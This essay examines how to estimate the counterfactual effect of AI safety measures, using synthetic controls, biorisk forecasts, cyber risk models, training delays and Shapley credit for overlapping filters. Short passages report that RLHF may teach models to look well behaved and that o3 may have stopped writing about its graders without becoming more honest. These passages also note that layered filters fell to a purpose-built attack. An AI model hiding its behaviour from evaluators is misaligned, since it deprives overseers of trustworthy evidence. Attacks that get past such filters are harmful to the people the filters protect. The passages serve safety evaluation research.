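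Swinfield and colleagues also tested the complaint about satellite data. In 36 project areas, an EU dataset showed a median deforestation rate of 0.26% a year, compared with 0.17% in the projects' own measurements. Global datasets therefore do not always detect less deforestation than local ones. The comparison answers only part of the complaint, because the 2023 study had used a different global dataset, and projects had not published the rates for their comparison areas.

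Critics could still argue that every evaluation missed some local threat that also influenced where projects were set up. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) tested how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the over-crediting. They compared it with travel time to the nearest town, the strongest influence they could measure. Five of 23 projects had claimed no more than the estimates supported. A hidden factor as strong as travel time would raise that number to 10, one twice as strong to 15, and one three times as strong to 17. Even in that last case, six projects would still have claimed too much, and no one has identified a factor that strong.

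The same approach would suit the deepfake study. Researchers could estimate how much the number of posts typically increases after the release of a better image generator, then calculate how many times larger that increase would have to be to account for the gap on Website A.

### From fixed baselines to updated ones

West and colleagues recommended "dynamic" baselines, which are based on deforestation in comparison areas over the same years as the project. If a recession or a new law slows deforestation everywhere, the baseline falls too, and the project gets no credit for that decline.

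Carbon markets have only partly reformed how they set baselines. Verra published a new method in November 2023 under which it manages baseline setting itself, according to the campaign group Third World Network. *The REDD controversy*, by the carbon credit rating firm Calyx Global, reports that the new method also cut the crediting period from ten years to six. These changes make it harder for developers to choose a flattering forecast and make a bad forecast expire sooner, but the baseline is still a forecast. In April 2026, the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection tropical forests despite being oversold tenfold* described the old methods as largely phased out and their successors as not yet fully in use. Swinfield and colleagues argue that independent baselines are not enough and that certifiers should issue credits only after checking results against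 a credible comparison.

Updated baselines also have weaknesses. Suitable comparison areas may not exist or may not last as long as the project, and someone who profits from a high baseline could damage them deliberately. Updated baselines also do not correct for displacement, which the forest literature calls leakage. A review of 75 projects found that they deducted an average of 2.6% for activities that moved elsewhere and 4.4% for effects on markets. A separate study of the forest sector put average leakage at 39.6%, with estimates ranging from −10% to 100%. At that average, a project that prevents the loss of 100 hectares on its own land saves about 60 overall, but with the average deductions it would claim credit for about 93.

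A regulator that rewards AI companies for preventing harm could avoid the original mistake by fixing the donors and the formula in advance, and calculating the credit only after the year's data are in. It would have to replace any donor that adopted the safeguard, and track displaced harm separately.

### Where AI has donors and where it does not

Synthetic controls work best for AI rules that apply in one place, when many similar places lack the rule and have recorded the same harm in the same way for years. A state chatbot law could qualify. Sixteen states had passed one by the end of July 2026, so a study of a seventeenth state's law could use the remaining 33 states as donors, and the smallest possible p-value would be 1/34, or about 0.03. If 15 of those donors then passed their own laws, only 18 would remain, and the smallest possible p-value would be 1/19, just above 0.05. Italy's temporary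 ban on ChatGPT would also have been a good case, since most of Europe could have served as donors.

Product launches offer fewer donors. Corpus and colleagues used a synthetic control when they added New Zealand and India to their Change.org comparison. With Australia, this gave them three donors, so the smallest possible p-value for any one treated country was 0.25. The analysis could therefore support their main result but not establish it alone.

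The method mostly fails for a single frontier lab. *On the Assumptions of Synthetic Control Methods* (2021) proves that suitable weights exist if the treated unit and its donors are stable over the period, the donors are similar enough to each other, and they overlap with the treated unit in what drives their outcomes. OpenAI's competitors meet few of these conditions. ChatGPT has more users than any of them, so no weighted average of their totals could match its own. Using rates per conversation would avoid that problem. With five competitors as donors, the p-value could not fall below 1/6. Each new model can suddenly change a company's rate of harm, making previously fitted weights useless. Competitors also copy successful safeguards, which would hide the effect, and receive the users whom a safeguard turns away, which would exaggerate it.

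If several labs release much more capable models within a few weeks and anyone can use them, no country or platform can serve as a donor for estimating what would have happened without that jump in capabilities.

A lab might find donors inside its own product. To evaluate a new safeguard for conversations about self-harm, it could take topics that the safeguard does not cover, such as medication, eating disorders or debt, and weight them so that their combined rate of bad answers tracks the past rate for self-harm. This has the same weakness as comparing deepfakes with other pornography, since a new model may improve some topics more than others. The lab can test for that using a model release that predated the safeguard, by fitting the weights on data from before that release and checking whether the mix still tracked self-harm conversations afterwards. If the mix failed the two tests that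 Mitchard and colleagues applied to forests, the lab should not use it to claim credit for the safeguard.

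## Forecasts and models of what would have happened anyway

A synthetic control needs a record of past harm, which the most serious risks from AI don't have. For example, there is no known case of anyone starting an epidemic with an AI model's help. The count may well stay at zero even if a safeguard against this does nothing, so an evaluator has to rely on people's judgement of what would happen without the safeguard, or on a model that calculates it.

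### Asking experts about both worlds

A conditional forecast is the probability of an event assuming that something else is true. If forecasters give one probability with a safeguard in place and another without it, the difference is their estimate of the safeguard's effect.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) presents such forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the study, reports that 78% of the experts had a doctorate and 59% had expertise in both fields.

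Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again under various assumptions. One was that by early 2026 AI would match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Another was that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of annual risk |
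|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The package of safeguards would have AI companies keep their most advanced models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, and major economies require makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. It cut the median risk estimate by 0.85 percentage points, or about two-thirds. A before-after comparison would instead show risk rising from 0.3% to 0.4%. An AI company could not credit its jailbreak filters with the whole reduction, because part of it came from screening by DNA and RNA makers.

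The difference between two medians can differ from the reduction a typical expert expects. Suppose three experts put the risk without a safeguard at 0.5%, 1.2% and 3%, and the risk with it at 0.4%, 0.2% and 2.9%. The median falls by 0.8 points, from 1.2% to 0.4%, but two of the three experts expect a reduction of only 0.1 points. A study should therefore also report the median of the reductions that each expert expects.

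A conditional forecast can also mix up what a safeguard does with what its existence reveals. Governments are more likely to require DNA screening if they have already had a scare. In this invented example, a dangerous world and a safer one are equally likely, and screening halves the risk in both:

| | Risk without screening | Risk with screening | Chance that governments require it |
|---|---|---|---|
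| Dangerous world | 2% | 1% | 80% |
| Safer world | 0.2% | 0.1% | 20% |

If a forecaster learns only that governments require screening, there is an 80% chance that the world is the dangerous one, and the average risk is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 0.1% = 0.82%. If governments do not require it, that chance is 20%, and the average risk is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.56%. Both forecasts are correct, but comparing them makes screening appear to increase risk, even though it halves the risk in each world. It is better to ask what would happen if someone introduced or removed the screening requirement on a given date and everything before that date stayed the same.

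The same problem affects forecasts about capabilities. If AI matches the best virologists by early 2026, it has also advanced quickly in general, so some of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect other abilities.

### Checking forecasts against results

FRI's baseline went out of date almost immediately. Most participants expected AI to match the best team of virologists only after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 already did so in April 2025. If the experts' conditional forecasts were right, the risk for 2028 was then closer to 1.5% than 0.3%.

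A later survey suggests that forecasters did not revise their estimates that much. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that FRI surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after August 2025. Their median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the definition now included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. This was a different panel, and some members may not have known about o3's result. But the gap is a reason to doubt that people's answers to "what if" questions predict how they will react when the condition comes true.

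That survey was mainly meant to test forecasts against the Active Site trial, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with and without AI.

| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters got both the starting level and the effect wrong. Their medians implied that AI would add 15 percentage points, but the trial found a difference of −1.4 points, with wide uncertainty. A regulator who used the forecasts to estimate how much a perfect refusal could prevent would have expected far too much. The virologists knew the most about laboratory work and were the least accurate, though this could partly be chance because there were only 17 of them.

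After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked participants to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median estimate rose to 0.7%. A fivefold rise in laboratory success roughly doubled the forecast risk, because an attacker has to do much more than complete the laboratory tasks.

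The forecasts also varied widely. In the first survey, the middle half of estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%. If two people at the ends of that range agreed that a safeguard halves the risk, one would credit it with averting 0.0025 percentage points a year and the other with 0.5.

Laboratory trials can show whether forecasters understand one step, but experience will not soon show whose epidemic forecasts are right. Suppose the annual risk of an epidemic is 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 88% (0.9875¹⁰) without safeguards and 96% (0.996¹⁰) with them. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore be only weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

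### Building a risk from its parts

A single probability does not show which part of an attack a safeguard affects. A quantitative risk model splits the attack into parts and estimates each one separately. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to do this in six steps. Analysts choose a scenario, divide it into measurable parts and estimate each part without AI. They then choose indicators of what AI can do, such as test scores, and ask experts how each part would change as those scores rose. Finally, they combine the estimates. For cyberattacks,

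annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the chance of completing every step. To calculate it, analysts multiply the chance of the first step by the chance of each later step, given that the attacker has got that far. The following figures are invented:

| | No AI | AI without a safeguard | AI with a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
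| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Chance of breaking in | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of then spreading through the network | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of then getting paid | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Annual damage | $10 million | $32.4 million | $21.6 million |

The safeguard removes all of AI's help with breaking in and averts $10.8 million of damage a year. Damage is still more than twice the no-AI level, because AI also attracts more attackers, speeds them up and helps them once they are inside. The safeguard's credit depends on these other effects. If AI had improved only attackers' chance of breaking in, damage without the safeguard would have been $15 million, and the safeguard would have averted $5 million.

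The safeguard's counterfactual is the middle column, because criminals would still have AI without the safeguard.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It bases its no-AI estimates on threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. For one kind of attack, it also uses a Delphi study, in which nine cybersecurity experts made estimates, discussed their disagreements and then made new estimates. The experts judged how each part of the attack would change as AI scored better on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests made up of hacking tasks. Language models playing the role of experts supplied estimates on a larger scale, and a human expert checked them for implausible values.

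Each estimate came with a range. A computer repeatedly drew values from those ranges and combined them to get a range for the total damage. The best AI systems of the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and systems able to do every task in the tests would raise it further. No single part accounted for most of the increase. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of completing a step. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures yet.

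A regulator's first cyber model could still be useful for comparing safeguards. If two experts disagree about how much a filter would achieve, they can use the model to see whether the disagreement is about the number of attackers, the chance of breaking in or something else. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* similarly divides the risk into six quantities, so a reader can change one and redo the calculation. The paper draws on a survey that FRI helped to run.

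### Whether the models project a moving baseline

The cyber models project only how risk changes with AI capabilities. Murray and colleagues describe them as "static, forward-looking mappings" from capabilities to risk. If a new AI model scores higher on the hacking tests, an analyst can read off a higher risk estimate without asking the experts again.

But the mapping from scores to risk is fixed, so a given score implies the same risk in 2025 and 2028, even if companies have fixed their software or criminals have moved to new targets. The no-AI baseline is fixed too. To estimate what would happen in 2028 without a safeguard, an analyst would need to add forecasts of the scores models will reach by then, the models criminals will use, and the defences companies will adopt for their own reasons. Once models can do every task in a test, the score stops rising, whatever happens to the risk.

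Murray and colleagues suggest checking a model against experience. If the model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no effect, analysts should review it. But this check compares damage before and after, so better defences could hide a real tenfold increase.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model that includes time explicitly. In the model, a lab divides its computing among capabilities research, safety research, and serving customers. One policy takes computing from customers for early safety research and leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, this policy lowers it to 51%, and if it is 25%, to 14%.

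The policy appears to be worth 24 percentage points in one case and 11 in the other, mainly because of the starting assumption. Models like this one add up the danger over time into a cumulative hazard, H, and

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

H falls by a little under half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second. Anyone who publishes a modelled reduction in percentage points should therefore also publish the assumed risk without the policy, since that assumption can more than double the credit the policy gets.

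### Simulating people with language models

Some researchers use language models to simulate how people would react to a policy. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects.

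Those experiments measured how people answered questions soon after reading a short text. The effects of a safety law depend on how companies, regulators and attackers respond to each other over years, and there are few past cases for testing a simulation of that. A model may also appear to predict the effect of an old policy because its training data included the result.

In the cyber study, language models simulating experts gave probabilities close to the human experts', but they predicted less total risk and their estimates were less uncertain. The gap in total risk widened as the hacking tasks got harder, so it was largest for the highly capable systems that matter most. For a fairer test, researchers could publish a simulation's predictions of reporting delays before New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January, then compare them with what companies do.

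### When a safeguard buys time

A safeguard on one company's model often postpones harm instead of preventing it permanently. Suppose a new capability would cause two harmful events a year if anyone could use it. The first model to have it is closed, and its safeguard blocks all such misuse. Eight months later, an open-weight model has the same capability, and people can remove its safeguards. Then

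events averted = events per year × length of the delay in years = 2 × 8/12 ≈ 1.3

An evaluator who credited the safeguard with averting two events a year would claim ten over five years, more than seven times the correct number. The calculation assumes that attackers switch to the open model at once. If they take another four months to find it and get it running, the safeguard averts two events in total.

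The safeguard may still be useful after the eight months, because the closed model will have gained new capabilities. If one new capability of this kind appears every year and open models always follow eight months later, the safeguard averts about 1.3 events each year. It delays a different capability each time, and the credit ends if the company stops protecting its newest models.

Estimates of the open-model lag vary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in November that leading US companies are "rarely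 more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the last two figures are a rough guide to the open-model lag, though some Chinese models are closed.

In the example, the safeguard would get credit for half an event if the lag were three months, 1.2 events if it were seven months, and two events if it were twelve. A company could quadruple its claim by choosing the longest estimate over the shortest. It should measure the lag for the particular danger, because an open model that is three months behind on general tests could be much further behind in virology, or not behind at all.

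The lag may also change. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main US advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power, and that this computing power will speed up research as AI does more of the work. If so, the lag could grow, though it could shrink if US companies slowed down and others did not.

### Six weeks of delay and two to three days of difference

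In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that pretraining would not start until at least January. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said the delay of at least six weeks would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it.

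The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5–7% of its length. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the effect is small because the company's research continues during the delay, and adds that the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

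The arithmetic makes more sense given that a lab's researchers can keep testing new methods with existing models while the lab waits. A training run that starts in January can use whatever they discover in December, so it should produce a better model than a run that started in November. The lab mainly loses the help the new model would have given its researchers during the six-week delay.

The same group's modelling gives larger effects for measures that restrict research itself:

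| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, and 4 weeks until it can automate nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait 60–90 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |
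| Limit capabilities research to 15% of computing from January 2027 | About a year until an "intelligence explosion" |

The last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which calls it a rough estimate. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress in which AI improves AI.

A waiting period has a larger effect than a single late training run because it applies to every new model. Suppose each model doubles the speed of research. During a 14-day wait, the lab keeps working at the old speed and does what would take seven days with the new model, so it loses the other seven. Over four models, it loses 28 days.

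Gould and Bostock (2026) obtained similar results for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They estimated that a 60-day wait would postpone it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. But they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent evidence. If that model is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, all these estimates, except perhaps the one for the cap, could be wrong in the same direction.

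Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with the estimate of two to three days, because a six-week delay could erase much of a company's lead while barely changing when dangerous capabilities arrive. If a competitor would reach those capabilities a week after Anthropic, even a complete halt by Anthropic would postpone their first appearance by only a week.

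The number of days also leaves out the delay's main purpose. If better security prevents someone from stealing the model, the benefit could be much larger than that of a few extra days. An evaluator would have to estimate the chance of theft with and without the security work, and ask whether Anthropic would have done the same work without postponing the run.

### Delays that shrink, and delays that prolong exposure

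The delay caused by a limit on AI development can shrink after the limit ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers a limit on the computing used in training. Labs would have an "overhang" if they could quickly build much more capable systems once the limit ended. Progress would then speed up, but only if the limit ended suddenly and labs could catch up to where they would have been without it. A limit that would delay a capability by a year if it lasted might delay it by only four months if a government lifted it early. Using the full year in the formula above would triple the credit.

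Slower progress can also keep people exposed to each level of danger for longer, and Gan's model includes this drawback. When a lab moves computing from capabilities research to safety research, safety knowledge has more time to grow before each new capability arrives, but each stage lasts longer.

Suppose a stage of AI development lasts one year and carries a 1% risk of catastrophe per year. If a slowdown stretches the stage to two years, the total risk rises to about 2% unless safety work reduces the annual rate. The slowdown lowers the risk of that stage only if it cuts the annual rate to below about 0.5%. Later stages may still benefit from the extra safety research, so the calculation has to cover them too. Counting only how many months a dangerous capability was delayed would miss both the longer exposure to risk and the possible benefit to later stages.

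### Safety work that companies would fund anyway

Some safety work may change very little because companies would have paid for it themselves. A developer whose chatbot insults customers or makes up legal cases has a commercial reason to fix it. If a safety researcher supplies the fix this year and the developer would have found an equally good one next year, the researcher deserves credit for one year of better behaviour.

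The argument has a more pessimistic version, in which safety work reduces the safety effort of others. Companies and governments often act after visible failures. If researchers remove those failures, managers may move staff to other projects and legislators may lose interest. Risk then tends to return towards the level that people are willing to tolerate, which is why this can be called the equilibrium argument. In its simplest form,

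net reduction = direct reduction × (1 − share offset by reduced effort elsewhere)

Suppose a technique would by itself prevent 60 failures a month. If the company then drops other protections that would have prevented 45, the net reduction is 15. If it drops enough protections to let all 60 return, the net reduction is zero.

Net risk can even rise if a safety technique fixes only visible problems. For example, a company might have 100 minor failures a month and a 1% annual risk of a disaster that shows no early signs. A new technique cuts the minor failures to 20 a month but doesn't change the risk of disaster. If the company responds by halving the work that keeps the disaster unlikely, and the annual risk rises to 2%, users will see fewer failures even though a disaster has become twice as likely.

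How often this happens is an empirical question, but full offsetting seems unlikely. The summer of 2026 showed how strongly companies and legislators react to an alarming incident. This does not mean they relax by the same amount when a safeguard prevents one, since people do not usually notice a disaster that never happened. Staff who build a safeguard may also go on to improve it and argue for more.

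Commercially useful work can be worth doing even if companies would eventually do it, because doing it sooner prevents harm in the meantime. If a chatbot would otherwise give 300,000 bad responses about self-harm in a year, introducing a complete fix four months earlier prevents 100,000 of them. The benefit of delaying capabilities can be calculated the same way.

Credit also depends on the quality of the fix. A company under pressure might train its chatbot to refuse every conversation that mentions suicide, which would prevent embarrassing transcripts but leave users without help. Research that produces a more careful response deserves credit for the improvement over blanket refusal, even though the company would have acted anyway.

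The equilibrium argument is weakest for work that companies have little incentive to do. The DNA screening in FRI's survey costs DNA makers money, but most of the benefit goes to people who aren't their customers. Deception tests that users never notice have a similar problem. Without outside funding or regulation, companies would probably do less of this work, so each contribution is more likely to add something that wouldn't have happened anyway.

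Contrary to the equilibrium argument, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) claims that Anthropic can lower the total risk from AI compared with a world in which it did not exist. Amodei calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. If so, one company's safety work would increase safety efforts at others.

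This evidence comes from the head of the company that would receive the credit. It also doesn't show when competitors would have adopted the same practices on their own. Amodei acknowledges the downside that a company at the front of the field also speeds the field up. An estimate of Anthropic's effect would have to subtract that acceleration, and there is no way to observe the same field without Anthropic for comparison.

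### The dispute over training from human feedback

The best-known disagreement about the counterfactual effect of safety research concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose the better of two answers from a model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Safety researchers helped develop the technique as a way to get models to do what people want, and it became a standard part of making chatbots.

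Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, assessed its effect in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post published in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. He defended the early work, arguing that researchers cannot make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have a basic solution working, and that many proposals more ambitious than RLHF use the same components.

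Critics had argued that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that RLHF had contributed little to revenue so far, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected it to matter more over time, but thought other people would have developed it by then anyway. He also warned that if safety researchers had held the technique back, they would have created an overhang, in which people underestimated AI for longer and progress was more abrupt once people realised what it could do.

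Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He argued that RLHF was important to ChatGPT's success, and that this success drew a great deal of investment into AI. Christiano answered that a ChatGPT trained on good example conversations would have had much the same effect.

The dispute therefore depends on a product that nobody released, a ChatGPT without RLHF. The closest evidence is an OpenAI experiment from before ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred a small RLHF-trained model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. But the original GPT-3 had no special training in following instructions, so it is the wrong baseline for Christiano's claim. Ouyang's team also trained models to imitate good answers, and people preferred RLHF models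 of the same size.

This result is evidence that the two methods weren't interchangeable, but we can't infer from it how many people would have used a somewhat worse ChatGPT, or how much less investors would have spent. ChatGPT would also still have been free and easy to use.

Both sides have to use the same counterfactual for benefits and harms. If other developers would have produced RLHF a year later, safety researchers deserve credit for at most one year of better-behaved chatbots and blame for at most one year of faster investment, apart from any lasting consequences of that year. Christiano's case is strongest if the early start led to research on harder problems that no one would otherwise have done, and Habryka's if the early investment set off a race that a later start would have avoided. Both cases depend on lasting consequences, which are harder to estimate than the year itself.

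Another criticism of RLHF is that it hides problems. A model trained to please human judges may learn to look well behaved, and people who see fewer failures may do less to prevent serious ones. Christiano considered this objection but was not persuaded. The worry is reasonable for training of this general kind, since OpenAI later had difficulty telling whether o3 had become more honest or had merely stopped writing about its graders. But to use it against the early research, critics would also need to show that companies would otherwise have left the failures visible. A company that wanted to sell a chatbot would probably have hidden them by some cruder method.

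### When people take more risks because they feel safer

People may also take more risks when a safeguard protects them, which is called risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that safer cars led people to drive more dangerously, so that extra pedestrian deaths offset the lives saved among people in cars. Later studies have often found smaller effects. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) that seat-belt laws saved lives, with no significant evidence that drivers became less careful.

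A company that installs a better monitor for its AI agents might compensate by letting them handle more tasks, giving them access to more systems or no longer asking staff to approve their actions. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a month and causes harm in 2% of them, or 20. If a monitor halves the rate to 1% and the company then gives the agent 3,000 tasks a month, the number of harmful events rises to 30.

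How much credit the monitor deserves depends on why the company expanded. If the company would have stayed at 1,000 tasks without the monitor, the monitor led to ten additional harmful events a month, along with whatever benefits the extra 2,000 tasks brought. If competition would have pushed the company to 3,000 tasks anyway, there would have been 60 harmful events without the monitor, so it prevented 30. A company can make the two cases easier to tell apart by recording its planned number of tasks and its agents' planned permissions before it decides whether to install the monitor.

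## Dividing credit among overlapping interventions

AI companies usually run several safeguards at once. If a company measures each one separately and adds up the results, it can claim to have stopped more harm than anyone attempted.

Suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts on a chatbot in a month. Filter A would stop 800 of them by itself, and filter B would stop 700. If the filters fail independently, B is no more likely to miss the attempts that A misses than any others, so

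attempts that get through = 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 60

Together the filters stop 940. A alone catches 240 of these, B alone catches 140, and both catch the other 560. Double counting comes from those 560, because either filter would have stopped them on its own.

A safeguard's first-in credit is its effect when used alone, and its last-in credit is the effect it adds when all the others are already in place. For filter A, these are 800 and 240 (940 − 700). First-in credits count the 560 shared attempts twice, and last-in credits leave them out. The Shapley value averages a safeguard's added effect over every order in which the safeguards could be introduced. With two filters there are only two orders, so A's value is (800 + 240) ÷ 2 = 520.

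| | Filter A | Filter B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-in credit | 800 | 700 | 1,500 |
| Last-in credit | 240 | 140 | 380 |
| Shapley value | 520 | 420 | 940 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the 940 attempts that the filters stopped. For any number of safeguards, n, the formula is

Shapley value of i = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

S is any set of safeguards that does not include i, |S| is the number of safeguards in it, and v(S) is the harm that set prevents. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the safeguards in S come before i.

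### When both filters miss the same attempts

Filters often miss many of the same attempts, especially if they are trained on similar data. Suppose A alone still stops 800 attempts and B alone still stops 700, but 150 now get through both instead of 60.

| | Independent misses | Misses that often coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts stopped | 940 | 850 |
| Last-in credit, A | 240 | 150 |
| Last-in credit, B | 140 | 50 |
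| Shapley value, A | 520 | 475 |
| Shapley value, B | 420 | 375 |

Testing each filter alone would not reveal the problem, because the first-in credits are the same in both columns. B's last-in credit falls by almost two-thirds, but its Shapley value falls by only 11%. If a company published only Shapley values, B would look almost as useful as before.

A fairly small shared weakness can cause this. If about 138 of the 1,000 attempts use a method that always beats both filters, and the filters fail independently on the rest, 150 get through. In the worst case, B misses everything A misses, so 200 get through and B adds nothing.

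Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examined this risk in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) by comparing seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which they might fail, to see how far the failures overlap. Their analysis is conceptual, so it can identify shared weaknesses but not estimate how often they would matter.

Experiments on filters give more direct grounds for concern. In *STACK* (2025), Ian McKenzie and colleagues built a system that filtered both prompts and answers, and tested it on a set of requests related to catastrophic misuse. Existing attacks never succeeded. An attack designed for layered systems succeeded 71% of the time, and a version developed without access to the target system succeeded 33% of the time. Anthropic responded to a similar weakness by switching to filters that check each answer together with its question.

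These results suggest a company should not multiply two filters' failure rates to estimate how often both fail unless it has tested them together against people trying to get past both. The filters may fail independently on ordinary misuse, but attackers look for cases that both miss and use them repeatedly.

### Safeguards that work only together

Some safeguards have no effect without each other. For example, a monitor might only flag suspicious accounts, leaving staff to suspend them, and the staff might have no other way to find those accounts. If the monitor and staff stop 600 attempts together, each has a first-in credit of zero and a last-in credit of 600. The last-in credits sum to 1,200, twice the number of attempts stopped, while the Shapley values are 300 each.

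Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe a farmer who needs to move a rock too heavy for one person. The first worker can't move it alone, so the second appears to do the whole job, though both are equally necessary. A farmer who judged future workers by the first one's results would never hire anybody. Similarly, a company that tested the monitor and the team one at a time would see no benefit from either and scrap both.

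If the last-in credits of two safeguards add up to less than their combined effect, that suggests the safeguards overlap, while a higher sum suggests they depend on each other. With more than two safeguards, some can overlap while others depend on each other, and these effects partly cancel out in the sum.

### Why attributable fractions can exceed 100%

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they divide cases of a disease among its causes. An attributable fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred without a particular risk factor. Levine (2006) explains in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* that the fractions for different factors usually sum to more than 100%, because a case often depends on several factors and removing any one of them would prevent it.

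In a hypothetical group of 100 strokes, 60 require both smoking and high blood pressure, 20 require only smoking, 15 require only high blood pressure, and 5 require neither. Smoking's attributable fraction is 80% and high blood pressure's is 75%. Both are correct, but they sum to 155%, though removing both factors would prevent only 95% of the strokes. *Why population attributable fractions can sum to more than one* (Rowe, Powell and Flanders, 2004) discusses such totals.

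A sum can also be too high because of a calculation error. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their cancer risk and a different 30% have one that triples it. Applying a standard formula to each exposure separately gives fractions of 16.7% and 37.5%, which sum to 54.2%, but the two exposures together account for only 44.4% of cases.

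The paper presents this as evidence that fractions don't add up even when nobody has both exposures, but the discrepancy arises because each calculation leaves the other exposure out of the average risk. If an unexposed person's risk is 1, the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.8. The first exposure contributes 0.2 of that and the second 0.6, so the correct fractions are 11.1% and 33.3%, which sum to 44.4%. An AI company could make the same mistake by expressing each safeguard's effect as a percentage of a different total.

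In 1995, Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller proposed a way to divide the total without double counting. Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, define its main component as

sequential fraction for factor j = (risk without the factors in S − risk without those factors or j) ÷ current risk

S is the set of factors already removed. Averaging this fraction over every order of removal gives an average attributable fraction, which is the Shapley value.

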